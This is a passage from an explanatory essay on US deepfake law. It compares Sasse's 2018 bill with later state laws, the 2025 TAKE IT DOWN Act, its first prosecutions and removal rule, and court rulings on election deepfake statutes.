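Kerr wanted any deepfake law to be "a lot narrower" but didn't offer a text. Delfino drafted a proposed Pornographic Deepfake Criminalization Act, which takes most of its definition of a deepfake from Sasse's bill but applies only to sexual material. Her proposal replaces the facilitation clause with a requirement that the offender know of, or recklessly disregard, both the lack of consent and the harm that distribution could cause. Both the person whose face appears and the person whose body appears must consent. The proposal exempts anyone who reasonably believes that the distribution touches on a matter of public concern.

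Delfino's draft covers only sexual material, so it excludes Kerr's examples, since neither Sally nor Bob has any pornography. It also covers people who post faked pornography without intending a further offence, whom Delfino thought the Sasse bill would miss. But it is harsher in other ways, with a basic maximum sentence of five years instead of two. A service provider could also be guilty if it distributed the material with "reckless disregard", which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. This lower standard might satisfy Franks, but it would give Citron more reason to fear that providers would delete material hastily, although only sexual material.

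Langa was concerned with elections and national security, and warned that a catch-all clause about criminal or tortious conduct risked being too broad. Langa proposed naming the harms and requiring a link between them and the offender's intent, but thought a general clause might still help fill gaps if it was tied to those harms. Langa also favoured an express exception for satire and parody, and time limits like those in Texas and California, whose election laws apply only in the last 30 or 60 days before a vote. Like Delfino, Langa was less worried than Citron about pressure on platforms, and suggested making them liable if they refused to take down malicious deepfakes.

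A law that names specific harms will miss the ones it doesn't name. A fake that shows a teacher hitting a pupil could end the teacher's career, but it is neither pornography nor election interference. Citron and Franks seem to have wanted to avoid this problem. In July 2019 they were working with an unnamed member of the House on a bill about digital impersonation in general, according to Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes*. The article also reported that experts found the early bills too broad, too vague or too weak.

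Sasse could also have kept the bill's structure but narrowed the offence by replacing "criminal or tortious conduct" with a list of serious offences, such as fraud, extortion and stalking, and requiring that the deception itself help to bring them about. Deleting "tortious" alone wouldn't have been enough, because the bill also covered crimes under local law, and a loud party can break a local noise ordinance. The narrower version would have spared Sally, Bob and the student with the fake voice message. It would also have made the duplication objection harder to answer, because everything on the list was already a crime.

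## What later laws and court rulings show

Since 2018, most legislatures have written deepfake laws that each cover one kind of harm, usually sexual images or elections, instead of creating a general crime like the one Sasse proposed. The first state laws passed in 2019. Virginia already had a law against spreading nude pictures to coerce, harass or intimidate someone, and extended it to fakes. Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. California instead passed one law that let candidates sue over deceptive recordings distributed maliciously in the last 60 days of a campaign, and another that let people sue over faked pornography of themselves.

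The Texas law fits Sasse's Trump–Putin video better than his own bill did, because a prosecutor has to prove intent to influence an election rather than an underlying crime or tort. But the law wouldn't apply if someone posted the video in September or faked only the audio of a conversation.

The reporter Beck writes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that almost every state had at least one deepfake law by the time Congress passed its own in 2025. The state laws most often covered sexual images, and more than half the states had laws on election deepfakes.

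A few states have adopted something like Sasse's approach. In 2025 New Jersey made it a crime to make or share deceptive recordings as part of a plan to commit another offence. Washington State also made it a crime to distribute fakes to defraud, harass or threaten, or for any other unlawful purpose. New Jersey's version seems to leave out torts, which would address part of Kerr's objection.

In June 2019 Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in Congress, which would have required people to label the deepfakes they made. Those who left off the label could have faced up to five years in prison if they intended, for example, to interfere in an election. People who make deepfakes to defraud others would not label them, so in practice the bill would mostly have given prosecutors an extra charge. Clarke reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but it did not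 pass.

The deepfake provisions that became law, in the defence act that Trump signed in December 2019, were closer to Murphy's failed amendment of the year before. They required intelligence reports on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and set up a competition with up to $5 million in prizes for ways of detecting them, but did not create any new crime.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

A 2023 case in Aledo, Texas, led to the first federal criminal law aimed at deepfakes. A student had turned ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes and posted them on Snapchat. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2024. The session ended before it became law, but in 2025 the Senate passed a new version by unanimous consent and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May.

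The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish certain intimate images, real or fake, and required platforms to remove them on request. Its rules on fakes compare with those in the Sasse bill as follows.

| | Sasse bill (2018) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the fake shows | Anything a real person says or does | Nudity or sexual conduct |
| How realistic | Would seem authentic to a reasonable observer | Indistinguishable from an authentic image to a reasonable person |
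| Conduct | Making a fake in order to distribute it, or distributing one | Publishing a fake online, or threatening to |
| Consent | Irrelevant | A defence for images of adults |
| Knowledge | Distributor must actually know it is fake | Must "knowingly publish" the fake |
| Intent | To facilitate a crime or tort | Adults: intent to harm, or actual harm. Minors: intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade, or to arouse |
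| Exceptions | Whatever the First Amendment protects | Includes police work, medicine, court filings and good-faith reporting; for adults, also matters of public concern |
| Maximum prison term | Two years, or ten if violence or effects on government were foreseeable | Two years, or three for images of minors |
| Platforms | No duty to remove anything | Must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request |

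Unlike the 2018 bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 doesn't require prosecutors to show that a deepfake would facilitate another crime or tort. This closes the gap that Delfino identified in 2019. The Act's exception for matters of public concern resembles one in the statute she proposed.

The Act covers a narrower subject than Sasse's bill, but within that subject it is stricter in one way. Someone who publishes a fake nude of an adult as a joke, with no wish to hurt her, is guilty if it causes her psychological, financial or reputational harm. However, the Act doesn't make it an offence to create such an image. If the police find fake nudes on a pupil's phone before he has posted or threatened to post them, they can't use the Act, whereas Sasse's bill would have covered him if they could prove what he meant to do with the images.

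There is no direct evidence that the drafters of this Act, or of any other deepfake law now in force, worked from the Sasse bill, although it came first. A shared reasonable-person test is not evidence of borrowing, because the test is common in law. California's 2024 election law is closer to Sasse's wording. It covers media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", which is Sasse's phrase with "observer" changed to "person". Its drafters may have borrowed the phrase, perhaps indirectly, or arrived at it independently. The clearest sign of influence is still the 2019 Massachusetts bill that Langa compared with Sasse's, which did not pass.

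### The first prosecutions

In April 2026, James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nudes and sent one victim's co-workers fake videos of her having sex with her father. He also posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, the Act's term for intimate deepfakes.

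Strahler received fifteen years in September, as 404 Media reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Since the Take It Down Act allows two or three years for an offence, most of that sentence must rest on the other charges. The case therefore does little to show that a new crime was needed. Local police had already charged Strahler with a municipal offence and served him with a protection order, Beck writes, but the messages started again three months later. Federal agents stopped him, and they could have arrested him for cyberstalking under older law.

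Two arrests in May 2026 are better evidence that a new crime was needed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which were viewed millions of times, and that Arturo Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50 women. Some of Hernandez's alleged victims were not public figures. Prosecutors charged both men only under the new Act, and each faces up to two years in prison. They did not allege that either man had threatened or blackmailed anyone. If the allegations are true, Shannon and Hernandez are the kind of defendants Delfino had in mind.

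The Sasse bill might have covered them too, but only if a court accepted that posting the albums was meant to facilitate a tort. That would be even harder to show for CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The government seized both sites in June 2026, when they held hundreds of thousands of pornographic fakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A site with "fake" in its name can argue that it deceived nobody, which is a good defense against a claim for defamation or false light. A federal judge still found probable cause that the sites were violating the 2025 Act. Probable cause is a low standard, but the judge didn't have to find a tort.

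The seizures also show that Chesney and Citron's doubts about foreign defendants do not apply in every case. Italian police had reported the site to American authorities, who shared evidence with French police, who arrested a man in Nice. Such cooperation can work against a pornographer in an allied country, but it would not help against a Russian intelligence officer.

By July 2026 Beck knew of three people charged under the Act. He thought it useful against the most prolific offenders but was unsure how well it would prevent isolated cases, such as one student making a fake of another. So far federal prosecutors have taken only extreme cases, as Chesney and Citron predicted.

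### The 48-hour rule

The removal duty has been in force since 19 May 2026. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, enforces the rule. The FTC (2026) wrote to large platforms, including Meta, Reddit and Snapchat, shortly before the duty took effect. It later sent warnings to a dozen websites offering "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. A violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

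Critics of the Take It Down Act mostly accept the crime it creates and object to its removal system. A person requesting removal must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, but the Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest it. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to removal, so a news site's readers could lawfully post a newsworthy nude photograph that a platform would still have to delete. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal system may cover more content than the crime does, and that the FTC's chairman is politically close to Trump. Trump had told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody got treated worse online than he did.

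Cruz responded by citing the Aledo case. The victims' families had tried for months to get the pictures removed, but Snapchat took them down within an hour of hearing from him. "It should not take a sitting senator getting on the phone," he said. His office also called the bill narrowly tailored, noting that a fake has to look real to a reasonable person. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat who had blocked the bill, negotiated changes before it passed to specify which sites it covered. For example, the final text excludes email and broadband providers.

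These are reasonable answers about why victims need a deadline and what counts as a fake, but they don't address false requests. A platform has two days to decide, may be fined if it refuses, and is immune if it removes material in good faith, so it has a strong incentive to delete.

Citron's worry about hasty deletion therefore applies more to this law than to the Sasse bill. The rule also solves the problem Franks raised, because nobody has to prove that the platform knew the image was fake. But Franks's group, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, criticised the removal system while supporting the law's aims. It feared that platforms friendly with the administration would ignore real complaints, and that false complaints would overwhelm other platforms.

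It's too early to tell whether either has happened. In September 2026 the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it seems not to have sued a platform yet.

### Election laws in court

Laws on election deepfakes, the ones that address what Sasse feared, have done much worse in court. The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

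AB 2839 applied to the people who posted deceptive election content. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* describes it as covering material that someone distributed knowingly and with malice, from 120 days before an election until, in some cases, 60 days after it. The U.S. District Court, E.D. California, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), struck it down under the First Amendment. Because the law singled out speech by its content, Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest but found that the law restricted far too much speech to serve it:

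- **Harm.** The law covered fakes "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's electoral prospects, whether or not they hurt anyone. Under Alvarez, an intent to deceive voters was not enough to make up for that.
- **One-sidedness.** It penalised fakes that harmed a candidate and ignored those that flattered one.
- **Who could sue.** Anyone who received the content could bring a case, where defamation law requires a plaintiff to have suffered the harm.
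- **Alternatives.** Privacy torts, copyright and defamation "already provide recourse" to people whose reputations suffer, and fact-checking might also work.

The law exempted satire and parody only if the creator added a disclaimer. Kohls's lawyers said the required label would not fit on his videos, and the judge held that it would spoil the joke. A similar exception would have given Sasse's comedian little protection.

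Mendez ruled against AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he had already found the conflict when he entered judgment in August 2025. California appealed in September. Kohls's lawyers say the main brief opposing the appeal, from March 2026, defends the Section 230 ruling and adds First Amendment arguments. Their page lists no decision from the Ninth Circuit.

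Other courts have ruled both for and against people contesting election deepfake laws. Minnesota made it a crime in 2023 to spread certain deepfakes before an election. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged that law too, but a federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025. She found that the law didn't threaten Kohls's labelled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The Eighth Circuit upheld her decision later that year, but neither court decided whether the law was constitutional. In September 2026, Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled on First Amendment grounds for a political campaign group accused of breaking a new election deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

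Sasse's proposed crime would be easier to defend in court than AB 2839. Judge Mendez suggested that California could save its law by limiting it to false speech that causes "legally cognizable harms", such as intimidating voters, and the Sasse bill's facilitation clause sets a similar limit. But Mendez's limit would require the speech to cause the harm, while the Sasse bill required only that the defendant intend it. A court could probably accept that for fraud, since the law already punishes attempted fraud, but it might hesitate if the intended act was a tort that never happened.

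The point about alternatives is EFF's earlier argument that existing law is enough, applied here as a reason to strike down a statute. It has less force against the Sasse bill, which covered only deepfakes meant to facilitate conduct that was already a crime or tort. That limit made the bill weaker as policy but helps it somewhat constitutionally. The Section 230 ruling on AB 2655 would not affect a federal crime.

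The same reliance limits what the bill could do, as a New Hampshire case shows. Before the 2024 primary, voters there got calls in a fake version of Joe Biden's voice urging them not to vote. Prosecutors charged Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Because the Sasse bill required proof of intent, a federal jury might well have had the same doubts. A regulator was able to fine Kramer $6 million for the calls without a deepfake law.

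Even a law that targets a single harm, such as sexual images, can be too broad. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Minnesota ban on nudification technology. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad".

### Bills that rely on lawsuits

Two proposals in Congress would leave enforcement mainly to the people depicted in deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't expressly let victims sue. A 2022 federal law lets them sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers fakes is unsettled, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. One of the proposals, the DEFIANCE Act, would settle the question by letting victims sue over fakes. The Senate passed it in 2024, but it lapsed in the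 House. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent in January 2026, and it still needs the House's approval.

The NO FAKES Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in May 2026, is broader and would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, sexual or not. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee would vote on it in June. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* later reported that the committee had approved what appears to be the same bill, although a few senators wanted to resolve First Amendment concerns before a full Senate vote.

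Neither the Sasse bill nor the NO FAKES Act would help much against a forger who is anonymous or has no money, but the threat of lawsuits under the NO FAKES Act would give platforms a stronger reason to delete doubtful clips. According to Tech Times, a platform could be liable for up to $750,000 per work under that act, while the crime in the Sasse bill would be hard to prove.
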